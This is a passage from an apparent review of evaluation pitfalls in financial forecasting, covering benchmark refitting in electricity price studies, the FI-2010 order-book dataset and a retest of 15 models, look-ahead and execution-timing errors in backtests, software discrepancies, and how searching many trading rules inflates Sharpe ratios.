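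The size of this change is uncertain. About three-quarters of it comes from 2020, and its p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.51 as the test allows for longer dependence between days. The ranking also reverses under mean squared error, with errors of 0.0054 for the trees and 0.0101 for the linear model. A single oil fund accounts for 95 per cent of that difference, and forecasts made on one day in April 2020 account for two-thirds of it.

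How much refitting matters also depends on the model. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), which does not use financial data, found that models trained on many series at once lose little accuracy when retrained rarely, while models of single series lose more. Audrino and Chassot trained their machine-learning models separately for each share, so training them only once may have reduced their accuracy more.

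### Electricity prices

In electricity markets, unequal data has usually favoured the new model. Jędrzejewski, Lago and colleagues (2022), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, reviewed 25 years of work on wholesale prices and found that researchers often refit a new model frequently but estimate the benchmark only once. They did not count the papers that do this. They also criticise test sets that cover only four weeks from a single market, and the tuning of models on test data.

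Suppose a benchmark was fitted when power cost about 50 euros, and it forecasts tomorrow's price as 20 + 0.6 × today's price. At 50 euros it forecasts 50. If the price settles at 100 euros, it forecasts 80 and misses by 20 every day. Refitting would raise the constant to 40 and remove the error. A new model that the researcher refits every day would therefore appear far better, even if it had the same form as the benchmark.

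The simpler model is not always more accurate when both models are refitted equally often. Jędrzejewski and colleagues compare a Lasso regression with about 250 inputs and a neural network with two hidden layers, both refitted daily. The network had lower errors in all five markets over two-year tests, though it needed up to 100 times as much computing.

Recent studies have largely adopted daily refitting for every model that needs training. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) retrains its statistical and machine-learning models every day. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) refits both its new models and the price-based ones daily on the latest 364 days. A 2026 paper titled *Electricity Price Forecasting* refits both benchmarks daily and gives them the same fuel prices as the new models.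 However, its neural-network benchmark uses the 42 weeks before the test for validation, while the new models use a different period.

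## Order-book forecasting on a shared dataset: 15 models retested

Researchers could avoid differences in data by testing every model on the same dataset. Those who forecast prices from order books have shared one, FI-2010, since 2017. In 2023 a team retested 15 models on it, and most scored below their published figures. On newer data from another exchange, all 15 had average F1 scores between 0.48 and 0.61, although several papers had claimed about 0.8 or more.

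### The order book and the FI-2010 dataset

An order book lists the standing offers to buy and sell a share at each price. The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, the best ask is the lowest price a seller will take, and the mid-price is the average of the two. At one moment on 1 June 2010, the best bid for the Finnish steelmaker Outokumpu was 12.61 euros, for 17 shares, and the best ask was 12.63 euros, so the mid-price was 12.62. A sale then filled that bid. The best bid and ask became 12.60 and 12.61, and the mid-price fell to 12.605.

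Ntakaris, Magris and colleagues (2017) built the FI-2010 dataset, described in *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data*, from about four million orders, cancellations and trades in five companies on the Helsinki exchange over ten trading days, from 1 to 14 June 2010. They kept one observation for every ten events, or about one every 3.4 seconds for each share, which gave 394,337 observations. Each observation contains the prices and volumes at the ten best levels on each side of the book (40 numbers) and 104 other figures calculated from the records. Under their agreement with the exchange, they published only rescaled data, so other researchers cannot reconstruct the original prices.

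The task is to predict whether the mid-price will go up, stay stable or go down. The dataset's labels depend on this quantity:

change = (average of the next k mid-prices − current mid-price) ÷ current mid-price

The label is "up" if the change is an increase of at least a set threshold, "down" if it is a decrease of at least that threshold, and "stable" otherwise. The horizon k is 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 observations, or 10 to 100 events. Some papers count horizons in observations and others in events, so "horizon 10" can mean 10 events or 100. All horizons below are in events.

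Ntakaris and colleagues give the threshold as 0.002, which probably means 0.002 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent. At the shortest horizon, 37 per cent of the labels are "up" or "down", so a 0.2 per cent threshold would mean that this share of the mid-prices moved at least that much within 3.4 seconds. If moves followed a bell curve and did not largely reverse, a typical daily move would then be about 20 per cent, which is far too high. For Outokumpu, 0.002 per cent is a fortieth of a cent, so any change in the mid-price would count as a move at the shortest horizon.

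### The score of always answering "stable"

The same threshold applies to every horizon, and prices have more time to move over longer ones, so the share of "stable" labels falls as the horizon grows. The table shows the class shares and the scores of a model that always predicts the most common class.

| Horizon | Up / stable / down (per cent) | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
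| 10 events | 18 / 63 / 19 | 63 per cent | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 20 events | 25 / 50 / 25 | 50 per cent | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 30 events | 28 / 43 / 29 | 43 per cent | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 50 events | 32 / 35 / 33 | 35 per cent | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 events | 37 / 25 / 38 | 38 per cent | 0.21 | 0.18 |

At the shortest horizon, a model that always predicts "stable" has a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1 for the stable class, which gives an F1 score of 1.26 ÷ 1.63 = 0.773. Its F1 scores for "up" and "down" are zero, so its macro F1 is 0.773 ÷ 3 = 0.26 and its weighted F1 is 0.63 × 0.773 = 0.49.

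One of the dataset's original baselines did little more than this. On unscaled data, a ridge regression had an accuracy of 63.7 per cent at the shortest horizon but an F1 score of only 0.268. When Ntakaris and colleagues rescaled the inputs, its accuracy fell to 48.0 per cent and its F1 score rose to 0.410, so which version is better depends on the metric.

*TensorLOB* (Gu and Mandic, November 2026) compared eleven models on FI-2010. At the shortest horizon, six of them had also learned to answer "stable" every time, so all six had the same accuracy, 70.7 per cent, and the same weighted F1, 0.586. These figures are higher than those in the table because the last three days of the dataset, which most researchers use for testing, had a larger share of stable periods. The macro F1 of the same answers would be 0.28.

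### The retest on the original data

Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) built a common software framework, LOBCAST, for the retest in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*. They chose 13 recent models from papers published between 2017 and 2022 and added two older network designs. One of the recent models, *DeepLOB* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2018), combines convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in the book, with an LSTM. Another, TransLOB, from Wallbridge's *Transformers for limit order books* (2020), uses attention, which lets a network weigh past events by their relevance.

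Like the original papers, Prata and colleagues used the first seven days for training and validation and the last three for testing. They trained every model five times at each of the five horizons, each time from a different random starting point. The table gives average F1 scores for nine of the 15 models. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, on American shares.

| Model | Published, FI-2010 | Retest, FI-2010 | Nasdaq, July 2021 | Nasdaq, February 2022 |
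|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransLOB | 0.873 | 0.594 | 0.577 | 0.504 |
| Axial-LOB | 0.820 | 0.734 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| BiN-C(TABL) | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.612 | 0.592 |
| DeepLOB | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| C(TABL) | 0.743 | 0.696 | 0.597 | 0.581 |
| ATNBoF | 0.671 | 0.409 | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| LSTM | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.569 | 0.561 |
| Simple network (MLP) | 0.518 | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.531 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.570 | 0.568 |

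TransLOB had the highest published score but came ninth in the retest. BiN-C(TABL), a tiny network with about 11,000 coefficients that learns to rescale its inputs, came first. Its retest average is higher than its published one because the retest includes horizons of 30 and 100 events, while its paper reported only 10, 20 and 50. Over those three horizons, both averages are 0.801.

### Why the published scores were higher

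Prata and colleagues suggest that missing code and missing training settings caused many of the gaps. Eight of the 15 models had no public code, and three had code only for a different software library, so the team rewrote all 11. Where a paper left out its settings, they tried up to 20 combinations of batch size and learning rate. About half the search runs failed to learn anything useful, so the search may have missed settings that work well.

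Missing code does not fully explain the gaps between published and retested scores. BiN-C(TABL) had no public code and matched its published score, while ATNBoF had code for the same software library and its score fell from 0.671 to 0.409. Scores also depend on chance in training. For five of the models, the F1 score had a standard deviation of more than 0.05 between runs, so a published score from a single run could be far from the model's average.

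Another cause is that the published scores do not all use the same kind of F1. At the shortest horizon, Wallbridge's table comparing TransLOB with earlier models gives C(TABL) an accuracy of 84.70 per cent and an F1 score of 0.776, and DeepLOB an accuracy of 84.47 per cent and an F1 score of 0.834. DeepLOB is slightly less accurate but appears to be far ahead on F1. The F1 scores appear to be averaged differently. For DeepLOB and TransLOB, recall equals accuracy, which Gu and Mandic point out is always true of weighted recall. For C(TABL), recall is lower than accuracy, so its F1 score is probably a macro average.

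Judging by these two models, the choice of average changes the score by roughly 0.06 at the shortest horizon. If the retest used macro averages, that would explain about half of DeepLOB's fall from 0.834 to 0.711 at that horizon. But it cannot explain TransLOB's fall from 0.916 to 0.605 at 100 events, where the two averages are close because no class dominates.

Prata and colleagues trained TransLOB with Wallbridge's published learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds. Wallbridge writes that the model was notably sensitive to its starting weights and needed a lot of tuning to prevent overfitting. The paper describes seven training days and three test days, with no validation days. If the tuning used the test days, the published score is in-sample. An error in rewriting the model for another software library is also possible, and the retest does not show which explanation is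 right.

### The retest on new data

For the second experiment, Prata and colleagues built two datasets in the same format from the order books of six Nasdaq companies, including Netflix and Cisco. One covers ten trading days in July 2021, and the other covers ten in February 2022, when markets were more volatile. They searched for new settings and retrained every model on the new data, so the scores show how well each design works when it learns from another market, not how well a network trained on Finnish shares predicts American ones.

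On FI-2010, the 15 retested models scored from 0.409 to 0.826. They scored from 0.531 to 0.612 on the 2021 data and from 0.480 to 0.595 on the 2022 data. The strong models scored lower on the newer data, and several weak ones scored higher. TransLOB's published lead of 0.355 over the simple network shrank to 0.022 on the 2021 data.

Part of this is probably overfitting to the shared dataset, which can happen even if every researcher keeps training and test data separate. If many teams test models on the same three days and publish only those that beat earlier scores, the published models have been selected using the test data, so their scores are partly in-sample. FI-2010's usual test period has only 15 combinations of share and day, and researchers have reused it for years.

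But Nasdaq is also a harder market to predict. Prata and colleagues describe it as more efficient and more liquid than Helsinki, with about three times as many events in the same number of days. If order books there contain less information about the next price move, every model will score lower, even if it was not overfitted. Testing the models on the same Finnish companies over a different two weeks would help to separate overfitting from market difficulty, but the study did not include such a test.

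The ranking also suggests that overfitting is not the full explanation. The six best models in the FI-2010 retest were also the six best on the 2021 data, and five of them were the top five in 2022. (Prata and colleagues say all six stayed on top in both years, but their table puts DLA eighth in 2022.) The FI-2010 results therefore did identify better designs, but greatly exaggerated the differences between them.

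The label rule also makes the new scores hard to interpret. Using one threshold for all six companies put 65 per cent of Cisco's training labels in the stable class at the 50-event horizon, but only 5 per cent of Netflix's. The models did best on Cisco, which Prata and colleagues attribute to its many stable periods. An average over the six companies therefore mixes quite different tasks.

### Higher scores on FI-2010, lower scores elsewhere

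Researchers still use FI-2010, and the best scores have kept rising. *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (Hedges, 2026) lists macro F1 scores, averaged over four horizons, of 0.868 for TLOB, 0.876 for MLPLOB and 0.868 for Hedges's own fast network. Berti and Kasneci published TLOB and MLPLOB in 2025.

In *Event History Over Scale* (October 2026), Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues tested TLOB on three other markets: Apple shares, Bank of America shares and European electricity. Macro F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.73 across three sizes of the model. The table compares the largest version's scores with TLOB's published scores on FI-2010.

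| Horizon | FI-2010 | Apple | Bank of America | European electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 events | 0.816 | – | – | – |
| 20 events | 0.827 | – | – | – |
| 50 events | 0.900 | – | – | – |
| 100 events | 0.928 | 0.653 | 0.731 | 0.617 |
| 200 events | – | 0.525 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| 500 events | – | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 events | – | 0.391 | 0.383 | 0.463 |

Both sets of results use the labels 10, 20, 50 and 100 for their horizons, but Schaurecker and colleagues count observations of ten events each, while the FI-2010 figures count single events. The only horizon in both sets is 100 events, which is labelled 10 by Schaurecker and colleagues and 100 in the FI-2010 results. At that horizon, the figures are 0.653 on Apple and 0.928 on FI-2010. A reader who matched the labels at "horizon 10" would instead compare 0.653 with 0.816, the FI-2010 figure for 10 events.

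The scores rise with the horizon on FI-2010 and fall with it on the other markets. Much of this difference may come from the labels. FI-2010's rule compares the average of the next k mid-prices with the current price. Zhang and colleagues had already found that this rule gave erratic labels on a year of London data, so there they replaced the current price with the average of the previous k mid-prices. Schaurecker and colleagues use a similar rule, comparing the average of ten future observations with the average of the latest ten.

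With this rule, part of the move that the model must predict has already happened. Suppose the mid-price was 10.00 for nine observations, has just risen to 10.10 and then stays there. The latest ten observations average 10.01 and the next ten average 10.10, so the label is "up", although the price does not move after the forecast. Under FI-2010's rule, the label would be "stable".

This helps a forecaster most at short horizons. If price moves are random and independent, 43 per cent of the variance of the labelled change at the 100-event horizon comes from moves that have already happened. A model that only checks whether the current price is above its recent average would get the sign right 73 per cent of the time. At 1,000 events, the figures are 3 per cent and 55 per cent. A high score at the shortest of these horizons is therefore partly a result of the label rule.

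The thresholds differ too. Schaurecker and colleagues set theirs at half the average size of the change in each dataset, including the test data. They acknowledge that this uses future information to define the labels, so one could not expect the same scores from a live system. They also report that always predicting "flat" at 100 events gives a macro F1 of 0.26 for electricity, 0.19 for Apple and 0.22 for Bank of America. TLOB scores far higher on all three.

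### Different scores for the same model on the same data

Two papers can also report very different scores for the same model on FI-2010. At a horizon of 100 events, Prata and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.776 for DeepLOB and 0.921 for BiN-C(TABL). On the same test days, Gu and Mandic measured 0.696 and 0.780. The way the F1 score is averaged makes little difference at this horizon, so a likelier reason is that Gu and Mandic trained all their neural networks with the same settings, which may not have suited every model.

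The weaker rerun affects Gu and Mandic's main claim, that their own model, TensorLOB, has the best scores on the dataset. At 50 events, they report a weighted F1 of 0.774 for TensorLOB and 0.773 for BiN-C(TABL). In the 2023 retest, BiN-C(TABL) scored 0.877 at that horizon. TensorLOB may be better than the rival models as Gu and Mandic trained them, but it has not beaten the best result for BiN-C(TABL).

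Makinde (January 2026) reports a still lower figure for DeepLOB, 0.335, in *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting*, an article in a student research journal. Makinde's own model scored 0.400. Makinde attributes the gap from earlier results to two stricter choices, splitting the data chronologically instead of randomly and using macro averaging.

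The chronological split and macro averaging explain little of Makinde's low score for DeepLOB. The 13 papers in the 2023 retest already used a chronological split, and macro averaging makes a large difference only when one class dominates. Makinde reports that 65 per cent of the labels are "stable", but that share fits the 10-event horizon, not the 100-event horizon the article names. The labels or the class weights may therefore belong to the wrong horizon. Makinde's DeepLOB also has about 58,000 coefficients, against about 140,000 in the retest, and takes 10 past observations as input instead of 100. These differences are a more likely reason for the low score than a stricter test.

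FI-2010 does allow some fair comparisons. When two models from one study share the same inputs, horizon, split and kind of F1, a large gap between their scores is meaningful. Hedges's comparison with TLOB and MLPLOB comes close to this standard, because all three models use the same 144 inputs, the same test days and macro F1. The new network beat the best published scores at horizons of 10 and 100 events, by 0.005 and 0.0025 respectively, in each of five training runs.

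Even so, the gains are small compared with the differences between days. In the original baselines, the F1 score of a ridge regression at 100 events had a standard deviation of 0.044 across nine test days, partly because the training data grew from one test to the next. An average over three days would have a standard error of about 0.025, ten times the smaller gain. The gap between two models tested on the same days is less noisy than that, because easy and hard days affect both. But Hedges's five runs vary only the random element in training, not the days, and Hedges notes that the single published scores do not allow a matched significance test.

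*Representation Learning of Limit Order Book* (Zhong, Lin and Yang, 2025) proposes a new benchmark of Chinese shares, with common rules for preparing the data, labelling it and scoring the forecasts. These rules would prevent mix-ups between macro and weighted F1 or between horizons of 10 and 100 events. Researchers could still gradually fit their designs to the test period, as may have happened with FI-2010, unless someone regularly adds new days that no model has been trained or tested on.

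## The same forecasts under different assumptions about timing and costs

Two researchers who share a dataset, a split and a model can still report different Sharpe ratios, because a backtest also needs rules about when each trade happens, at what price and at what cost. The decision time is when the model makes its forecast, and the execution time is when the trade goes through. In a valid backtest, the model uses only information from before the decision time, and the trade takes place at a later price. A chronological split does not guarantee this, because it does not restrict what data the model uses on each test day.

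### One rule changed at a time

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how much errors of this kind change a Sharpe ratio. They used daily prices and volumes for large companies, 439 from the S&P 500 in the US and 186 from the CSI 300 in China, with yearly walk-forward tests from 2016 to 2024. They compared six kinds of model: a momentum rule that ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days, ridge regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network that also uses data on related shares, an LSTM and a Transformer.

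Each model ranked the shares by their expected return over the next 5 or 20 days. Every day, the backtest put equal amounts into the top tenth of the ranking and charged 5 basis points (0.05 per cent) on the value traded. In the reference version, the model ranked the shares after the market closed and the backtest bought at the next morning's opening price. The researchers then changed one rule at a time, kept everything else the same, and recorded the change in the Sharpe ratio.

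The table shows what each change does on an example decision day, Wednesday 12 June 2024. In the reference version, the model uses data up to Wednesday's close and the portfolio buys at Thursday's open. The last column is for ridge regression on US shares at the 5-day horizon, where the reference Sharpe ratio is 0.68.

| Change | Effect on 12 June 2024 | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Centred rolling features | A five-day average covers 11 to 17 June instead of 6 to 12 June | +19.43 |
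| Normalisation on the full sample | The averages and standard deviations that rescale the inputs include data up to December 2024 | 0.00 |
| Correlation graph using later returns | The model looks for related shares in returns from late November 2023 to early December 2024, instead of the 252 trading days before 3 June | −0.05 |
| Trading at the same close | The portfolio buys at Wednesday's close, a price that the model has just used | −0.03 |
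| Trading at the same day's open | The portfolio buys at Wednesday's open, but the model uses Wednesday's high, low, close and volume | +21.65 |

The pattern was similar for the other models. The next table gives the results for US shares at the 5-day horizon.

| Model | Reference Sharpe ratio | Gain from centred features | Gain from the same day's open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 |
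| Ridge regression | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 |
| Network with related shares | 0.33 | 18.83 | 21.06 |
| LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 |

Across all models, both markets and both horizons, the other three changes moved the Sharpe ratio by between −0.31 and 0.48.

### Why the effects are so uneven

The two harmful changes give the model information about the return it is about to earn. Suppose a share opens at 100 dollars on Wednesday, closes at 103 and opens at 103.20 on Thursday. If the portfolio buys at Wednesday's open, the backtest records a one-day return of 3.2 per cent, but the model's inputs already include Wednesday's closing price, so it only has to pick shares that rose during the day. In the reference version, the portfolio buys at Thursday's open of 103.20 and gets none of that rise.

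Centred features have the same effect. Wednesday's features include prices up to the close on Monday 17 June, so they cover the whole of the portfolio's first one-day return, which runs from Thursday's open to Friday's open. The momentum rule doesn't use these features, so it gains nothing from them, but it does gain from trading at the same day's open because its 20-day return includes Wednesday's rise.

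Full-sample normalisation gives the model almost no information it can exploit. It subtracts one constant from each input and divides by another, and the constants are the same for every share on every day. An ordinary regression makes the same forecasts whatever the constants are, because its coefficients adjust. The penalty in ridge regression makes the forecasts depend on the constants, but only slightly when there are hundreds of thousands of training observations. Tree models depend on the order of the values, which rescaling doesn't change.

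The result of 0.00 does not apply to rescaling each share by its own highest price over the whole period, because that price differs between shares.

Studies outside finance also find small effects from ordinary rescaling. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets. Fitting the rescaling or similar steps on all the data raised AUC by no more than 0.005, while choosing among models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also reports a small average effect for rescaling.

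Full-sample statistics distort results more when they are used to alter the returns themselves. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines studies that trim extreme bond returns at a threshold calculated from the whole sample. An investor could not have known that threshold in advance, and trimming directly changes the measured profit. The bias is largest during financial distress.

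The correlation graph is nearly harmless because later returns show which shares will move together, but not whether they will rise or fall. Trading at the same close instead of the next morning's open adds only the overnight move, so it helps only if the model can predict that move.

### What a Sharpe ratio of 22 means

Adding 21.65 to 0.68 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 22.33, or about 1.41 a day. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a portfolio with this ratio makes money on 92 per cent of days, compared with 52 per cent for a portfolio with a ratio of 0.68. With a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, the portfolio with the higher ratio would multiply an investor's money by about 34 in a year. Zhang and colleagues present these values as a sign that a backtest contains information from the future, and do not suggest that anyone could earn such returns.

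Replacing Wednesday's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open lowered the Sharpe ratio of ridge regression on US shares in 2024 by 35.35, which confirmed that the error came from using information not yet available at the open. Higher trading costs did not expose the error. At 50 basis points, the reference version's Sharpe ratio on US shares was −2.43, but the version that traded at the same day's open still had a ratio of 14.73.

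The design has several limits:

- Three days of future prices is a severe leak. The study does not measure milder errors, such as a data supplier's time stamp that is wrong by an hour, which would be harder to notice.
- The researchers tested each error alone, so the results don't show how several small errors combine.
- They trained the LSTM and the Transformer for a single pass over at most 12,000 examples. The smaller gains of these two networks may reflect light training and not any resistance to leakage.
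- At least 422 of the 439 US companies have data on every day, so the sample mostly leaves out companies that failed or were taken over. This may raise the reference Sharpe ratio too.
- The backtest ignores the effect of the portfolio's own orders on prices.

### When trading at the same close matters

Same-close trading makes a larger difference for some models. *A Compact Selective State-Space Model for Cross-Sectional Stock Return Ranking* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to rank stocks by return, using five-minute prices and order-book data for about 1,000 mid-sized Chinese companies, and tests it on 2024. The simulated portfolio buys the top tenth of the ranking and bets against the bottom tenth, with no trading costs. The network needs data from the last five minutes of trading, so its ranking is available only after the market closes. The table shows the profits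 from the same forecasts, counted over three different periods.

| Period | Average daily profit | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Today's close to tomorrow's close | 0.739 per cent | 12.85 |
| Today's close to tomorrow's open | 0.756 per cent | 24.13 |
| Tomorrow's open to tomorrow's close | −0.016 per cent | −0.32 |

All of the profit comes from the night after the forecast, when nobody could have bought at the price in the backtest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the network as a better forecaster than its rivals, not as a trading strategy. The timing rule therefore invalidates the headline Sharpe ratio but not the comparison between their seven networks, which keep the same order when ranked by how well their forecasts match returns during the next day's session.

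This result probably differs from that of Zhang and colleagues because the inputs differ. Order-book data from the final minutes of trading may help to predict the next opening price, while daily prices and volumes contain much less information about it.

*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* has a similar gap in its backtest of forecasts for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The model knows the day's opening price, but the backtest counts the move from the previous close, part of which has already happened by the open. The Sharpe ratio is 3.46 without costs and 1.79 with costs of 20 basis points. The paper includes the backtest in an appendix, only as an illustration.

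Backtesting programs also fill orders at different times by default. Backtrader's *Order Management and Execution* explains that an order cannot use the closing price that triggered it, so the program fills it at the next opening price. Users can override this with an option called "Cheat-On-Close", which the documentation describes as "actually cheating". Zipline fills such orders at the next day's close, according to the support page *Zipline Backtest Order Instructions*. On default settings, the same strategy therefore trades several hours later in Zipline than in Backtrader.

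### A timing error can also lower the score

In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the models could learn to exploit the leak. Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, removed that possibility by fixing the portfolio decisions first and changing only the accounting. They tested four strategies that choose new holdings once a month, using nine US industry-sector funds and ten single-country stock funds, from 2018 to 2025.

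Time-series momentum buys every fund that has risen over the past year, and cross-sectional momentum buys the three with the highest past returns. Short-term reversal buys up to three funds that have fallen the most over the past five days. The fourth strategy buys up to three funds that gradient-boosted trees predict will rise.

In the baseline, the portfolio trades at the first close after the decision, pays 13 basis points on everything it buys or sells, and earns the return of a Treasury-bond fund on its spare cash. The first alternative deliberately makes the error of crediting the new holdings with the return of the day that ended when the strategy chose them. The second removes trading costs. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

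| Strategy | Baseline | Returns credited too early | No trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US sectors** | | | |
| Time-series momentum | 0.494 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Cross-sectional momentum | 0.596 | 0.572 | 0.630 |
| Short-term reversal | 0.439 | 0.055 | 0.531 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.529 | 0.409 | 0.606 |
| **Countries** | | | |
| Time-series momentum | −0.018 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Cross-sectional momentum | 0.329 | 0.313 | 0.364 |
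| Short-term reversal | 0.197 | −0.186 | 0.297 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.314 | 0.244 | 0.413 |

The timing error lowers six of the eight Sharpe ratios. It hurts the reversal strategy most, because that strategy buys funds that have just fallen and the error includes part of that fall in its returns. Its average return drops by about seven percentage points a year, or roughly 0.6 points for each monthly trade. A momentum strategy can gain from the same error because it buys funds that have risen. A low Sharpe ratio therefore doesn't show that a backtest is free of timing errors.

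Chan and Lee's intervals for the change in average return exclude zero in only three of the eight cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Trading costs and interest on cash

Removing costs raised the average return of every strategy, by 0.57 to 1.81 percentage points a year. The increase depends mainly on how much a strategy trades. In the sector funds, the reversal strategy traded 13.79 times the portfolio's value each year, which cost about 1.8 per cent of the portfolio at a rate of 0.13 per cent of the value traded. Time-series momentum traded 4.39 times the portfolio's value, which cost 0.57 per cent.

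Costs can therefore change which strategy ranks first. Among the country funds, cross-sectional momentum beats the gradient-boosted trees after costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.329 against 0.314. Without costs, the trees lead by 0.413 to 0.364. Both leads are small for eight years of data.

Interest matters most for strategies that often hold cash. Chan and Lee also examined an older strategy that switches each week among six funds and was entirely in cash for 47 per cent of the period. It grew by 2.05 per cent a year with interest on the cash and by 0.47 per cent without it. Even with interest, it did worse than the Treasury fund that served as its cash account, which grew by 2.50 per cent a year.

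The Sharpe ratio of this strategy also depends on what the researcher subtracts from its returns. If cash earns interest, the ratio is −0.04 after subtracting the Treasury fund's return. If cash earns nothing, the ratio is −0.31 after subtracting the fund's return and 0.11 with nothing subtracted. The formula in Zhang and colleagues subtracts nothing, so their ratio of 0.68 would be lower under Chan and Lee's convention. For a portfolio with an annual standard deviation of 20 per cent, subtracting a risk-free rate of 2 per cent lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.1.

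### Rankings under different execution rules

*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) ranked twelve trading strategies under two sets of assumptions. Five strategies took their signals from language models and seven used simple rules. All traded on simulated prices, which a language model cannot have read about in its training data. In the first setting, every order filled immediately at the closing price, with small fixed charges. In the second, orders filled one step later, with a limit on size and a charge for moving the price.

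With two assets and volatile prices, the five best strategies in the first setting all used simple rules. In the second, four of the top five used language models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.21 between the two settings, so about 60 per cent of pairs of strategies kept their order.

This is an extreme case. Each run had only 12 decisions, so one changed trade could noticeably alter the standard deviation used in the Sharpe ratio. The tau of 0.21 between the Sharpe rankings has a 95 per cent interval of 0.00 to 0.52. Rankings by total return agreed much better, with a tau of 0.70. In a version with ten assets and 11 of the strategies, the agreement between the Sharpe rankings was 0.85. Xue draws no conclusion about which kind of strategy trades better.

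### The same strategy in five programs

Two backtesting programs may calculate different results even with the same stated costs. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five programs, one of which they wrote. They tested the strategies on 30 groups of six S&P 500 stocks from 2020 to 2024. The table shows the largest difference in total return between any two programs, as a percentage averaged over the 30 groups.

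| Strategy | Cost in basis points | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Daily switching between two shares | 0 | 0.00 per cent |
| Equal or volatility-based weights | 18 | 0.18 per cent |
| Momentum and machine-learning signals | 18 | 0.28 to 0.49 per cent |
| 95 per cent of the money in one share at a time | 60 | 2.16 per cent |
| Complete change of holdings every month | 18 | 3.61 per cent |
| Complete change of holdings every month | 36 | 3.71 per cent |

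The difference of 0.18 per cent comes from the starting value. Two of the programs record the portfolio's value before deducting the trading costs of its first purchases, and the other three record it afterwards. Those costs are 0.18 per cent.

Yin and colleagues attribute all the differences to the way programs charge costs, because the five programs gave identical results for the strategy without costs. That evidence is incomplete, since they did not run the monthly strategies at zero cost. Doubling the costs also hardly changed the largest difference. They explain this by the starting-value convention, but the 0.18 per cent involved is only a twentieth of the 3.61 per cent difference.

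The programs agreed this closely only after the researchers had fixed Backtrader. By default, it divides the commission rate by 100, so a user who enters 0.0018 for 18 basis points pays 0.18 basis points. A strategy that replaces all its holdings every month buys and sells 24 times its capital a year, so it should pay about 4.3 per cent in annual costs, but with this setting it would pay 0.04 per cent. Backtrader also rejected some purchases because it had not yet processed the sales that would pay for them. The researchers left out another program, NautilusTrader, which stopped without an error message after 62 of the 1,258 trading days.

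Differences in accounting can change results even when neither method is wrong. Chan and Lee compared a program that lets portfolio weights drift with prices between trades to one that resets them every day. Over eight years, the final portfolio values differed by up to 3.89 per cent of the starting capital.

For most strategies, the choice among the five repaired programs matters little. None of the 15 strategies had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another. Yin and colleagues report that the five programs' total returns for one strategy spanned 1.04 percentage points over five years, which is about 2 million dollars a year on a portfolio of one billion. They warn of a difference of about 37 million dollars a year for that strategy, but this figure treats a 3.71 per cent difference in five-year total return as an annual one.

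## Searching thousands of trading rules on random prices

A backtest with correct timing, realistic costs and reliable software still gives a misleading Sharpe ratio if the researcher ran many backtests and reported only the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk that nobody could forecast, and then searched for the most profitable monthly trading rule.

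Each rule had four settings:

- The entry day was the business day of the month on which the rule opened a position, from 1 to 22.
- The holding period ran from 1 to 20 days.
- The stop loss was the size of loss, as a multiple of the price's volatility, at which the rule closed the position early.
- The side was either buying or betting on a fall.

The search covered 8,800 combinations. The best rule bought on the 11th business day of each month, held for four days and closed early after a loss of one unit of volatility. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.27, more than twice the US market's 0.51 for 1931 to 2020. According to a significance test, the probability that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero was less than 1 per cent. The prices were random, so the true ratio was zero. The test went wrong because it assumes that the researcher tried only one rule.

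### The sampling error of a Sharpe ratio

Even a single backtest measures a Sharpe ratio with a large error. Suppose a worthless rule has daily returns with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of T daily returns has a standard error of σ ÷ √T, and dividing by σ gives a standard error of 1 ÷ √T for the daily Sharpe ratio. Multiplying by √252 converts this to an annual figure. A backtest of y years has T = 252y trading days, so the annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1 ÷ √y.

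After four years the standard error is 0.5, and a worthless rule has a 2.3 per cent chance of a ratio of 1 or more. Using hourly instead of daily returns would not reduce the error, which depends only on the number of years.

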